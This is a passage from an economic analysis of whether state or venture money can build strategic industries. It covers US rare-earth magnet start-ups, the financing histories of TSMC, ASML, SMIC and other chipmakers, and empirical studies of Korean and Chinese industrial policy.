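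The loan may not have reached Vulcan yet. The Wire China described it as disbursed, but the Pentagon called it a conditional commitment, and *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), an entry on the campaigning website Follow the Grift, notes that nobody has reported a payment. The same announcement included an $80 million loan for ReElement, a refiner that supplies Vulcan with oxides from recycled electronics. Mishra's *ReElement withdraws from $80m Pentagon loan process* (2026) cites officials as saying that ReElement has since stopped pursuing its loan. Days after that report, ReElement's listed part-owner announced a separate $25 million federal award to expand the refinery, according to Semiconductor Today.

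One of Vulcan's investors is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner. Three Democratic senators raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The firm said it had no part in the federal deal, and the Pentagon said it had judged the deal on its merits. A start-up that depends on a government loan has to convince officials as well as customers, and political connections may make officials easier to convince, whether or not they did in this case.

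If Vulcan succeeds, it will have increased its capacity a thousandfold. It hopes to start work at the new factory in early 2027. *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push* (Demarest, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to supply the US Army's drone programme. Yet 10,000 tonnes would be only about 4% of the neodymium magnets that China made in 2024, and Vulcan would still need someone else to separate its rare earths.

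Phoenix Tailings is a closer test of the claim because it refines rare earths. It recovers them electrochemically from mine waste and already runs two plants, in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, that turn oxides into metal. In June 2026 the Pentagon conditionally agreed to lend it $500 million, about half the cost of a planned expansion (Stutt 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build 'Freedom Facility'*). In October the company announced a $375 million plant in New York State that should produce over 4,400 tons of oxides a year by 2028 (The Northern Miner). It is also seeking $54 million in state and local tax breaks and aid, about a seventh of the plant's cost (Sharp 2026, *Rare earths facility in Greece eyes $54 million in tax breaks*).

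Noveon Magnetics, in Texas, makes new rare-earth magnets from old ones, which avoids mining and most of the separation. It plans to produce more than 2,000 tons a year. The Defense Department awarded it $28.8 million in 2020, when it was called Urban Mining Company, so public support for rare-earth start-ups began well before the recent deals.

Cyclic Materials, a Canadian recycler, raised $75 million in August 2026, according to *Cyclic Materials raises $75m to expand rare earth production in US* (Mishra, 2026). The following month it opened a plant in Arizona that can process 25,000 tonnes of discarded components a year (Arnoldi, 2026). The plant's output of rare-earth material will be much smaller, because motors and similar parts are mostly steel and copper. Recycling suits venture funds better than mining does, since a company can begin with a small plant and has no radioactive waste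 to handle.

Another way to compete is to do without rare earths. Niron Magnetics (2026) announced a conditional federal commitment of up to $150 million for a factory in Minnesota that would make magnets from iron and nitrogen. Venture capital was designed for this sort of technical bet, because a magnet that worked well enough could let manufacturers avoid China's refineries altogether. But Niron also needs public money for its first large plant.

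None of these companies has yet shown that it can produce at the scale it plans, and they may soon be competing with one another. The Wire China calculates that American companies have announced nearly 40,000 tonnes of yearly magnet capacity, more than twice Lifton's estimate of American demand. If all the plants open, some will have to win foreign customers from Chinese companies that sell for less.

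## State money and private money in chip fabrication

Venture capital once funded a company that came to dominate a strategic input. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left the chipmaker Fairchild in 1968 to start Intel, and the financier Arthur Rock raised $2.5 million from outside investors within days. With about $3 million in all, the founders moved into a used factory building in Mountain View, California, and began selling memory chips the next year. Intel went public in 1971, three years after its founding and well within the life of a modern venture fund. By the 1990s it made most of the processors in the world's personal computers.

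Intel is therefore a clearer counterexample to the claim as worded than SpaceX is, though venture money funded only its first three years. After that, Intel relied on the stock market and its own profits, and during a slump in 1982 it agreed to sell 12% of its shares to IBM, a major customer, for $250 million. The American government also helped indirectly. Fairchild, where Noyce and Moore had learned to make integrated circuits, sold early ones for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer.

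A start-up could not repeat this today at the leading edge, where a fab costs $20 billion or more. Going from $3 million in 1968 to $25 billion in 2025 takes 13 doublings, or one every 4.4 years. The comparison is rough, because Intel's $3 million also covered wages, but it fits the rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years, known as Rock's law after the same financier. Consumer prices rose only about ninefold over the period. The $500 million venture fund in the earlier example would need fifty times its capital to build one $25 billion fab.

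### Taiwan's public start

By 1987, when TSMC opened, chipmaking was already too expensive for most private investors in Taiwan. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest in the company. The government provided about 48% of the starting capital and the Dutch electronics company Philips about 28%. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families and companies to supply the rest.

Much of what TSMC needed already existed at the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public laboratory. The institute had licensed a chip process from the American company RCA in 1976 and trained engineers to run it. It gave TSMC a team, a process and the use of a fab. Philips contributed better technology and patent licences, which protected TSMC from lawsuits.

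The government chose Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run TSMC, and let him decide what to make. He planned to manufacture other companies' designs and sell none of his own. Taiwan had few chip designers, so TSMC had to win foreign customers, who could compare its prices and defects with those of other factories. Intel became an early customer after its engineers demanded a long list of improvements. TSMC would have learned much less from selling to a protected home market.

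TSMC listed its shares in Taipei in 1994, and the government's stake has since fallen to about 6%. In 2024 the company spent about $30 billion on buildings and equipment, less than its net profit for the year. Taiwan's government could not have paid such sums every year, and it has not had to. The government's money mattered in 1987, when TSMC had no profits to reinvest.

### The long wait for EUV

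Philips and a smaller equipment maker, ASM International, set up ASML as a joint venture in 1984. ASM International could not afford the losses and withdrew in 1988, but Philips kept funding the company. ASML listed its shares in 1995.

American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography. When federal funding ran out in the mid-1990s, Intel organised a group of chipmakers that agreed to put about $250 million into three of these laboratories. ASML joined the group in 1999, and European research programmes later paid for part of the development. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that ASML built its first prototype in 2001 but needed nearly two more decades and billions of euros before commercial chips appeared in 2019.

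Customers paid for part of the last stage of development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion and to give it another €1.38 billion for research. Their shares normally carried no votes, so ASML's managers kept control of the work. The three chipmakers had good reason to pay, since they needed finer patterns and no other company was close to selling a machine that could print them. Rare-earth refiners have not found customers willing to fund them as generously.

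Governments therefore paid for EUV mainly before anyone knew whether it would work, and companies with other sources of income paid for most of the rest. An ordinary venture fund could not have waited from 2001 to 2019.

### China's Big Fund

China has kept the state involved for much longer. In 2014 the central government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It is a government guidance fund, a state-sponsored fund that buys stakes in companies in a favoured industry. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion). A second phase of 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The third is worth $47.5 billion and is shifting towards lithography and chip-design software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

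The Big Fund's three phases total about $99 billion. TSMC spent about $96 billion on buildings and equipment from 2022 to 2024 alone. The comparison understates Chinese support, because local governments, state banks and tax breaks added a great deal. But the Big Fund also had to pay for chip design, memory, packaging, machines and materials, while TSMC could concentrate on one business.

Officials and managers also stole or wasted some of the money. In July 2022 Chinese investigators announced that they were investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund. Soon afterwards they announced investigations of several executives at the company that managed the fund's investments. They also opened a case that July against Xiao Yaqing, the industry minister who had complained about rare-earth prices, but did not publicly link it to chips. In 2025 Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group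 Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy chip companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020.

Wuhan Hongxin, known in English as HSMC, shows how little a local government might check before it invested. The company started in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan on a fab for 14-nanometre and later 7-nanometre chips. (The numbers name generations of technology, and smaller means newer.) A private company with no record in chipmaking owned 90%, and a district government in Wuhan owned the rest. The private owner never paid in its promised capital. Hongxin nevertheless hired a famous former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-yi, and bought an advanced ASML machine, which it soon pledged to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out in 2020, and in early 2021 the company dismissed its staff without having made any chips.

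Hongxin came out of the same rivalry between local governments that filled Jiangsu with rare-earth refineries. A badly run refinery could still copy a working process and sell oxide, and its neighbours could buy its equipment if it failed. A half-built advanced fab is worth far less, because nobody can run it without hundreds of experienced engineers.

### SMIC's persistent lag

The Taiwanese-American engineer Richard Chang founded SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in Shanghai in 2000 with money from foreign investment firms as well as Chinese state bodies. State-owned shareholders gained influence after 2008, and the Big Fund later helped pay for new fabs.

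The approximate years in which SMIC and TSMC began production give some idea of its progress.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| Density of TSMC's 6 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

SMIC was about four years behind TSMC before foreign governments stopped it from buying the best equipment, so export controls cannot explain the whole gap. In the 2010s, SMIC kept pace with TSMC, which was advancing quickly, but did not overtake it. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process used no EUV, so SMIC could follow roughly the same route with older machines, but it could not follow TSMC's later switch to EUV.

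SMIC's newest process, called N+3, shows what it can do without EUV. The pitch of a pattern is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. For light of wavelength *λ*, the smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\text{NA}}$$

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. SMIC uses immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. Their wavelength is 193 nanometres and their NA is 1.35, so the limit is about 71 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 20.

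For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and found transistor fins, the thin ridges that carry current, about 32 nanometres apart. They infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart and turns each into four. To do this, SMIC coats the sides of each line, removes the line to leave two thin walls, and repeats the process on those walls.

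Every repetition adds steps that can go wrong. If a chip needed 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of chips, only 74% would survive them (0.99³⁰), before counting other faults. SMIC does not publish its yield, so outsiders cannot calculate the true cost.

SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which is impressive with DUV machines alone. Its finest wiring is even about 10% tighter than in Intel's latest laptop processors, though Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked. The finished Huawei processor performs like those in the best Android phones of three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core, using 1 watt instead of 4.5, though some of that difference comes from Apple's designs rather than SMIC's process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds the process well short of commercial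 5-nanometre ones, and TSMC has since moved to 3 and 2 nanometres.

SMIC is nevertheless a growing, profitable business. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Customers in China provided 90.8% of the revenue. Many of them have few alternatives for advanced chips, so their orders are weaker evidence of quality than the foreign orders TSMC received in its early years.

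### Memory and older chips

China has come closer to the leaders in memory chips. The city of Hefei agreed to pay four fifths of the first 18 billion yuan for CXMT, which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. A private Chinese chip designer agreed to pay the rest. CXMT's owners kept building even as the company lost more than 30 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024.

A worldwide shortage then greatly improved CXMT's finances. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier and more than five times SMIC's, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). CXMT's chief executive credited higher output, better yields and higher prices. Output alone can hardly have risen sevenfold in a year, so much of the increase probably came from prices and may not last. Still, CXMT could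 benefit from the shortage because it already had working fabs, and it had them because its owners had accepted years of losses.

Private owners can also cover years of losses. Samsung did so with money from its other businesses after it entered the DRAM business in the 1980s, while the South Korean government steered cheap credit towards favoured groups. CXMT still trails Samsung technically. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from both companies in versions of the same Huawei phone, and the CXMT chips were about one generation older in density.

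YMTC, in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. It began in 2016 with money from the Big Fund, Hubei province and Unigroup, and by 2022 its best chips had more than 200 layers of memory cells, as many as the leading manufacturers' chips. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers, so they depend more on depositing and etching films than on using lithography to print the finest lines. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 Chinese suppliers had over 40% of the Chinese market for deposition and etching machines but 18% for lithography machines.

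China has also gained ground in older logic chips (28 nanometres and above), which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. The market researcher TrendForce estimated in 2023 that China had 29% of the world's capacity for them and would have 33% by 2027. Making these chips is more like refining rare earths, because the processes change slowly, suppliers could until recently sell China nearly all the machines it wanted, and buyers care a great deal about price. A state that accepts low returns can keep adding fabs until private competitors stop investing. But a third of capacity is far from dominance, and most of these chips also have makers in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

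### The effort to replace ASML

Lithography has been China's weakest point, and state money has recently produced some results there. Shanghai Aishengna, a company with two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, has begun making immersion DUV machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). It plans to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 a year. Aishengna's registered capital is roughly a tenth of ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which Tom's Hardware puts at €9.3 billion.

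The first machines will go to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong for testing. Aishengna has not published their speed or accuracy. An earlier version, from the start-up Yuliangsheng, resembled a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Aishengna has taken over engineers from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, the state's older lithography company.

SMEE says that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its lithography systems, according to *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Such a percentage means little if the remaining components include the lens. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Financial Times finding that another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, uses lenses from the German company Zeiss in its machine. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

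Stanciuc also reports that Huawei, rather than a ministry, coordinates this work. The company, which its employees formally own, invests in the suppliers and persuades fabs to try their machines. It can do this because it buys chips, designs them and runs its own production lines. For years China had money and scattered suppliers but no customer willing to use an inferior machine while its makers improved it. Beijing now also requires new fab capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment, which guarantees sales but may protect poor machines from competition.

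EUV is much harder. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in a secret state project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. If China needed as long as ASML did after its first prototype, it would not have those chips until 2043. China should be faster, because it knows that EUV works, can study used ASML parts and has hired people who built the original.

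Much work remains on the light source alone. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, and a research group in Harbin has reached about 100 by a different method. A weak source can print a test pattern, but it exposes wafers too slowly for a commercial fab.

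South Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. They suspect that state-backed teams publicise prototypes to attract more funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. However, the experts cannot inspect the Shenzhen machine, and its engineers may know more than they have made public.

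### Why money has not been enough

TSMC, ASML and their suppliers keep improving while China tries to catch up. A Chinese company that needs five years to reproduce today's best process will then be five years behind, and it will close that gap only if it learns faster than the leaders. Chinese rare-earth refiners did not have this problem because separation methods changed slowly.

The leaders also learn from one another. A chip designer tells TSMC what the next product needs, TSMC tests new equipment with ASML, and ASML works with Zeiss on the optics. Chinese companies were part of this exchange until the late 2010s, and Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. Export controls have largely shut them out, which makes it hard to judge how well the state programme would have done without the controls. The controls have also helped Chinese toolmakers by giving domestic fabs a reason to buy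 from them. The domestic share of Chinese fabs' machine purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years.

Even leaders of China's chip industry are unhappy with how the money has been spent. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and a design-software company described the country's equipment makers as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. They may be right about lithography, where several weak teams were competing for the same few experts. But consolidation removes the competition that might reveal which team is best, and in rare earths China merged its companies only after competition had made them strong.

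### Rapidus and its missing customers

Japan is trying to enter leading-edge chip fabrication with a new company, Rapidus. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion, and IBM agreed to share its 2-nanometre technology. By April 2026 state support had reached ¥2.454 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). That is more than fourteen times the ¥167.6 billion that 32 private companies had invested by February, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026).

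The Japanese government has tried to keep officials out of Rapidus's daily decisions. It initially limited itself to 11.5% of the votes, rising to 40% if the company's management deteriorates, and took a "golden share" that lets it veto important decisions. The agreement provided for up to 60% of the votes if the government invested another ¥150 billion, which it did in June, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). This arrangement leaves the managers free while things go well, as Taiwan left Morris Chang free. But it may not help the government stop spending in time, because officials who gain control of a failing national project are under great pressure to spend more.

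The industry ministry now wants to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares by fiscal 2029, partly to make banks more willing to lend, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). With the subsidies already planned for fiscal 2027, public support would pass ¥3 trillion. Rapidus aims to begin mass production in fiscal 2027.

In July 2026 Rapidus had a working prototype transistor but no customer committed to buying in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). TSMC also opened without a guaranteed market, but in 1987 no other company specialised in making other companies' chips, whereas Rapidus has to win orders away from TSMC. An earlier Japanese rescue failed when the memory maker Elpida, which received public money in 2009, went bankrupt in 2012. Japan lost the company it had tried to save, but the money was not entirely wasted, because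 Elpida's factories survived under the American company Micron.

### Public money for Intel

The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories and gave companies a tax credit for building them. TSMC received a grant of $6.6 billion towards fabs in Arizona that it then expected to cost $65 billion, and it began making advanced chips there in late 2024. Intel won a larger grant, $7.9 billion, but postponed its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or later. Both companies had access to similar help, but TSMC had large profits and customers waiting, while Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024.

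In August 2025 the American government agreed to turn Intel's unpaid grants and other promised money into shares. It paid $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the company and took no seat on the board. The conversion gave taxpayers a share of any recovery, but Intel got little cash that the government had not already promised. Daleep Singh, a former American official, told ChinaTalk at the time that Intel had no customers for leading-edge manufacturing, so it could not lower its costs by producing more. Singh exaggerated, because Intel makes processors for its own products, but he was right that the main problem was a lack of outside orders.

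A large customer could help a chipmaker more than a passive government shareholder could. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it, but did not promise to have Intel make its accelerators. That November, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would probably have to build its own huge fab. A technology company with large profits can wait as long as a state can and, unlike Rapidus, can fill a fab with its own orders, but it would still have to learn how to make the chips.

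### Start-ups that want to change the light

Two American start-ups are trying to enter lithography with particle accelerators. Substrate, which wants to print chips with X-rays and run its own fabs, raised $100 million in 2025 at a valuation of over $1 billion. Its investors include Founders Fund, the early backer of SpaceX. One of ASML's EUV machines costs around $250 million, according to Reuters, more than twice what Substrate raised. If Substrate's method works as cheaply as it hopes, it could avoid much of the cost that keeps venture funds out of chipmaking. It would still need to develop light-sensitive coatings, masks and a complete manufacturing process, and ASML took eighteen years to get from its first EUV prototype to commercial chips.

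xLight has a narrower plan. It wants to build a more powerful light source for machines of the type that ASML already sells, so it can leave the lenses, the wafer handling and the fab to others. In December 2025 the Commerce Department provisionally agreed to invest up to $150 million in return for shares. A venture fund can make money from such a company without a new fab ever opening, because ASML or a chipmaker might buy it. ASML itself bought Cymer, its American supplier of light sources, in 2013.

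### Help at the start and control throughout

TSMC is the best example of state help at the start, but less successful state start-ups are easy to forget. The British government put £50 million into the chipmaker Inmos from 1978. Inmos designed admired processors but never earned enough to keep up with the cost of new fabs, and it passed to private owners in 1984. Public capital and good engineers were not enough. TSMC also found a service that foreign customers wanted, and its profits then paid for each new generation of fabs.

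Comparing TSMC with SMIC makes the case against continued state control look stronger than it is. SMIC started thirteen years later, against a much stronger leader, and has lost access to equipment that TSMC can buy freely. We also can't tell from their histories how either company would have done under the other's owners. But SMIC already lagged before the export controls, which suggests that state backing gave it no special advantage at the leading edge, and Hongxin and the corruption cases show how easily officials can misjudge chip projects.

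On this record, a state can help start chip companies that private investors would refuse to fund, but state money has not replaced the customers and reinvested profits that kept TSMC and ASML ahead. CXMT could change that judgement. It has survived long losses under largely public ownership and now has the revenue to pay for its own fabs. If it catches Samsung in DRAM after the shortage ends, China will have done in one part of chipmaking what it did in rare earths, and CXMT may by then depend on the state no more than TSMC did in the 1990s.

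## Statistical studies of industrial policy and state investment funds

No one can observe how a company would have done without state money, so economists estimate it in two main ways. Some compare industries that received government support with industries that did not. Others model an industry mathematically and calculate what would have happened without the subsidies.

South Korea suits the first kind of comparison because its programme began and ended when it did largely for political reasons. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and feared an invasion from the North. In January 1973 its president, Park Chung-hee, began a drive to build up steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, partly so the country could make its own weapons. Park's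 assassination in 1979 ended most of the programme.

Foreign lenders had been sceptical of such plans. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill because it believed the country had no comparative advantage in steel. The Korean government therefore relied heavily on directed lending at home. Subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates about five percentage points below normal, made up half of all domestic credit. The favoured industries also received tax breaks and exemptions from import duties.

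Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used industrial surveys from 1967 to 1986 to compare the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing. In its simplest form, the method subtracts one change from another:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

Here *T* is the average logarithm of output in targeted industries, and *N* is the same average for other industries. If output tripled in targeted industries and grew by half in the others, the estimated effect of the programme would be a doubling of targeted output.

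Targeted and non-targeted industries had grown at similar rates before 1973, which makes the comparison more believable. Afterwards, output in the targeted industries rose 128% relative to the others. Output per worker rose 17%, and relative prices fell almost 10%. A less detailed dataset that covers more years before 1973 gives an output gain of about 77%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is large. Much of the improvement in exports came in the 1980s, after the subsidies had ended, and a study that stopped in 1979 would have missed it.

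Lane did not estimate what the programme cost, so these results cannot show that it was worth the money. The evidence on efficiency is weaker than the evidence on growth. Plants in the targeted industries were between 0% and 6% more productive than others in the 1980s, but there are no plant-level figures from before the drive to compare them with. Park's government was also unusually free from lobbyists and unusually afraid of failure.

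### What China paid for its shipyards

Chinese shipbuilding is the closest measured case of a state buying a share of a world market. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and the national plan that began in 2006 made the industry a priority. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied the results in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014.

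China does not publish its subsidies to shipyards, so the three economists inferred them. They estimated what it cost to build a ship, expand a yard or open a new one. When these costs fell more after the policy began than other factors could explain, they counted the difference as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

New Chinese shipyards got cheap land, and existing ones got cheap long-term loans for expansion. Yards also benefited from cheap steel, export credits and loans to their customers. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy* explains that the loans and credits made new, unfamiliar yards more attractive to foreign buyers. Barwick and colleagues estimate that this support totalled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of what the yards earned from selling ships.

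| 2006–2013 | Without subsidies | With subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese yards opened | 64 | 143 |
| Chinese yards closed | 43 | 38 |
| Investment by Chinese yards | 33bn yuan | 80bn yuan |
| China's market share | 29% | 42% |
| South Korea's market share | 48% | 39% |
| Japan's market share | 23% | 20% |

About 70% of China's extra output replaced ships that Korean and Japanese yards would otherwise have built. Meanwhile, the Chinese industry became more fragmented. Its company-level Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013. China gained its share through many competing producers, as it had in rare earths in the 1990s.

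Over the long run, each yuan of subsidy raised shipyards' profits by only 0.18 yuan. Lower ship prices helped shipowners, but few of them were Chinese, and counting their gains raises the return only to 0.24 yuan.

More than two thirds of the subsidy money helped new shipyards open, which was the least effective way to spend it. Cheap land attracted small, high-cost builders that were often idle. On its own, support for new yards would have returned 32%, compared with 50% for production subsidies and 74% for investment subsidies. The combined return was lower than any of these because each subsidy made the others more wasteful. For example, help with running costs kept weak yards open after cheap land had attracted them.

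The subsidies were also poorly timed. The government handed out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when yards were nearly full and expansion was expensive. In the model, production and investment subsidies returned 38% if yards received them in the boom and 70% if they received the same amount in the slump that followed.

These results complicate the case for patient capital. With the same budget, permanent production and investment subsidies returned 47%, temporary ones 55%, and temporary ones reserved for efficient yards 75%. The best programme lasted three to five years. An inefficient yard has less reason to close if it expects permanent help. Shipbuilders do not need long to master the technology, at least for the simpler ships China mostly built, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign that yards' costs fell with experience. A rare-earth refinery or an advanced fab might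 need support for longer.

The government had difficulty choosing the efficient yards. In 2014 it published a "White List" of yards that would get priority for support. Of the 56 listed yards in the data, only 31 were among the 56 that the economists considered most profitable. The White List included more state-owned yards than the economists' list.

The study's main weakness is that it has no direct data on the subsidies. If Chinese yards became more efficient after 2006 for some other reason, the method would count part of that improvement as government money and overstate the programme's cost. Leaving out the newer yards, which may have had better technology, gave similar results. Some help, such as faster permits, also cost the government little. Still, the yards' gains would cover the subsidies only if the true amount were less than a fifth of the estimate.

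China may have received other benefits. The larger world fleet reduced freight rates, and a rough calculation suggests that this increased China's trade by $144 billion a year. That figure is not directly comparable with the subsidies, which averaged $11.3 billion a year, because a country gains much less from extra trade than the trade's full value. State-owned yards that build both commercial and naval ships also increased their deliveries of naval ships several-fold. The data on naval ships are limited, but a government might accept a large commercial loss in return for a stronger navy.

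### Learning from other countries' factories

Unlike ships, chips cost less to make as firms gain experience. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this in 1994, using quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. They found that costs fell by about 20% each time a firm doubled its experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

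Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, asked whether the same was true of other chips, and how much governments had subsidised them. For their estimates of learning, they used 17,089 survey responses about wafer orders that chip designers placed with contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. They left out memory chips, so their estimates cover a different part of the industry from Irwin and Klenow's. In slightly simplified form, they define a producer's experience *E* with one generation of chips as

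$$E = Y_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,Y_{\text{other}} + \mu\,Y_{\text{foreign}}$$

where the first term is its past output of that generation, the second its past output of other generations, and the third foreign producers' past output of the same generation. The weights *α* and *μ* measure how much of the other experience is useful. They found learning of about 22%, close to Irwin and Klenow's figure, and strong spillovers across borders. The two studies are not fully independent tests, because the later one borrows its learning equation from the earlier one.

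A hypothetical example shows why the foreign term matters to a government that wants to catch up. Suppose a newcomer has made 10,000 wafers, foreign producers have made a million, and a tenth of the foreign experience is useful to the newcomer. Its effective experience is then 110,000 wafers. If it lost access to the foreign knowledge, only 10,000 would remain, and its costs would be about 2.4 times as high, assuming costs fall 22% with each doubling of experience. Subsidies could pay for more production at home, but to make up for the loss the newcomer would have to raise its cumulative output to 110,000 wafers, eleven times its current total.

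Goldberg and colleagues reviewed the history of the chip industry and found no country outside the United States that had built one without substantial foreign technology. Every successful latecomer had also used aggressive industrial policy early on. This suggests that state support is often necessary, but a list of successes cannot show how often it works, because it leaves out failures such as Britain's Inmos, which also had state support.

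Spillovers also weaken the case for using subsidies to get ahead of foreign competitors, because those competitors learn from the subsidised production. The knowledge passes through licences, joint research, equipment suppliers, customers and engineers who change jobs, but companies or governments can close many of these channels.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's chip subsidies are not exceptional for the size of its market. They count $42 of support announced in China between 2010 and 2022 for every $1,000 of average yearly GDP, compared with $51 in South Korea. But almost all of the Korean figure seems to come from one $72 billion package announced in 2021, and governments often take years to spend what they announce. China's total would also be more than six times South Korea's, and the total is what matters to a foreign competitor.

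China is also not an outlier in a separate estimate from the survey data. This estimate counts unexplained differences in production costs between countries as subsidies, much like the shipbuilding study. But good management or cheap electricity could also reduce costs, and the survey does not identify individual factories. The estimate also excludes research grants, an important form of support for chipmakers.

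### Winning share and losing money

Studies of the whole Chinese economy are less favourable to industrial policy. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) used listed companies' accounts and land-sale records to estimate the cost of cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries. They put it at the equivalent of about 4% of GDP a year, or roughly $750 billion for an economy of China's size in 2024. Using a model, they also estimate that industrial policies reduce China's overall productivity by about 1.2%, because they draw workers and capital into businesses that use them less productively. Listed companies may not be typical, and the productivity estimate does not account for any security benefits.

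Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied the accounts of listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018 and found that direct subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity then grew more slowly than that of others. Even subsidies for research and new equipment were not associated with measurable productivity gains, though subsidised firms did employ more people. These findings do not prove that the subsidies caused the slow growth, since officials may have been rescuing firms already in decline. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the government is good at choosing firms that will succeed.

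International evidence is only slightly more encouraging. An IMF article republished by the business group EACCNY reports that direct subsidies are associated with a 0.5% rise in an industry's value added and a 0.3% rise in its productivity after three years. The industries in the sample grew by an average of 6.5% a year, so the gain in value added equals about one month's growth.

These findings are compatible with the Korean and shipbuilding results because the studies measure different things. A subsidy can make an industry much larger without making its firms more efficient, and it can help the industry take orders from foreign competitors while costing the country more than the industry earns. In the shipbuilding study, China's market share rose by 13 percentage points between 2006 and 2013, but the subsidies exceeded the yards' extra gross profits by 471 billion yuan, or about $5 billion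 for each point gained. This overstates the final cost, since the yards could still earn money after 2013.

Subsidies could capture the rare-earth market for much less money than shipbuilding. Subsidising the whole world's output at the rate Chinese shipyards received, nearly half of revenue, would cost about $3 billion a year. That is less than 0.5% of what IMF economists estimate China spends on industrial policy. Unlike a private investor, a government could lose most of this money and still consider it well spent if it valued its hold over foreign carmakers and armies.

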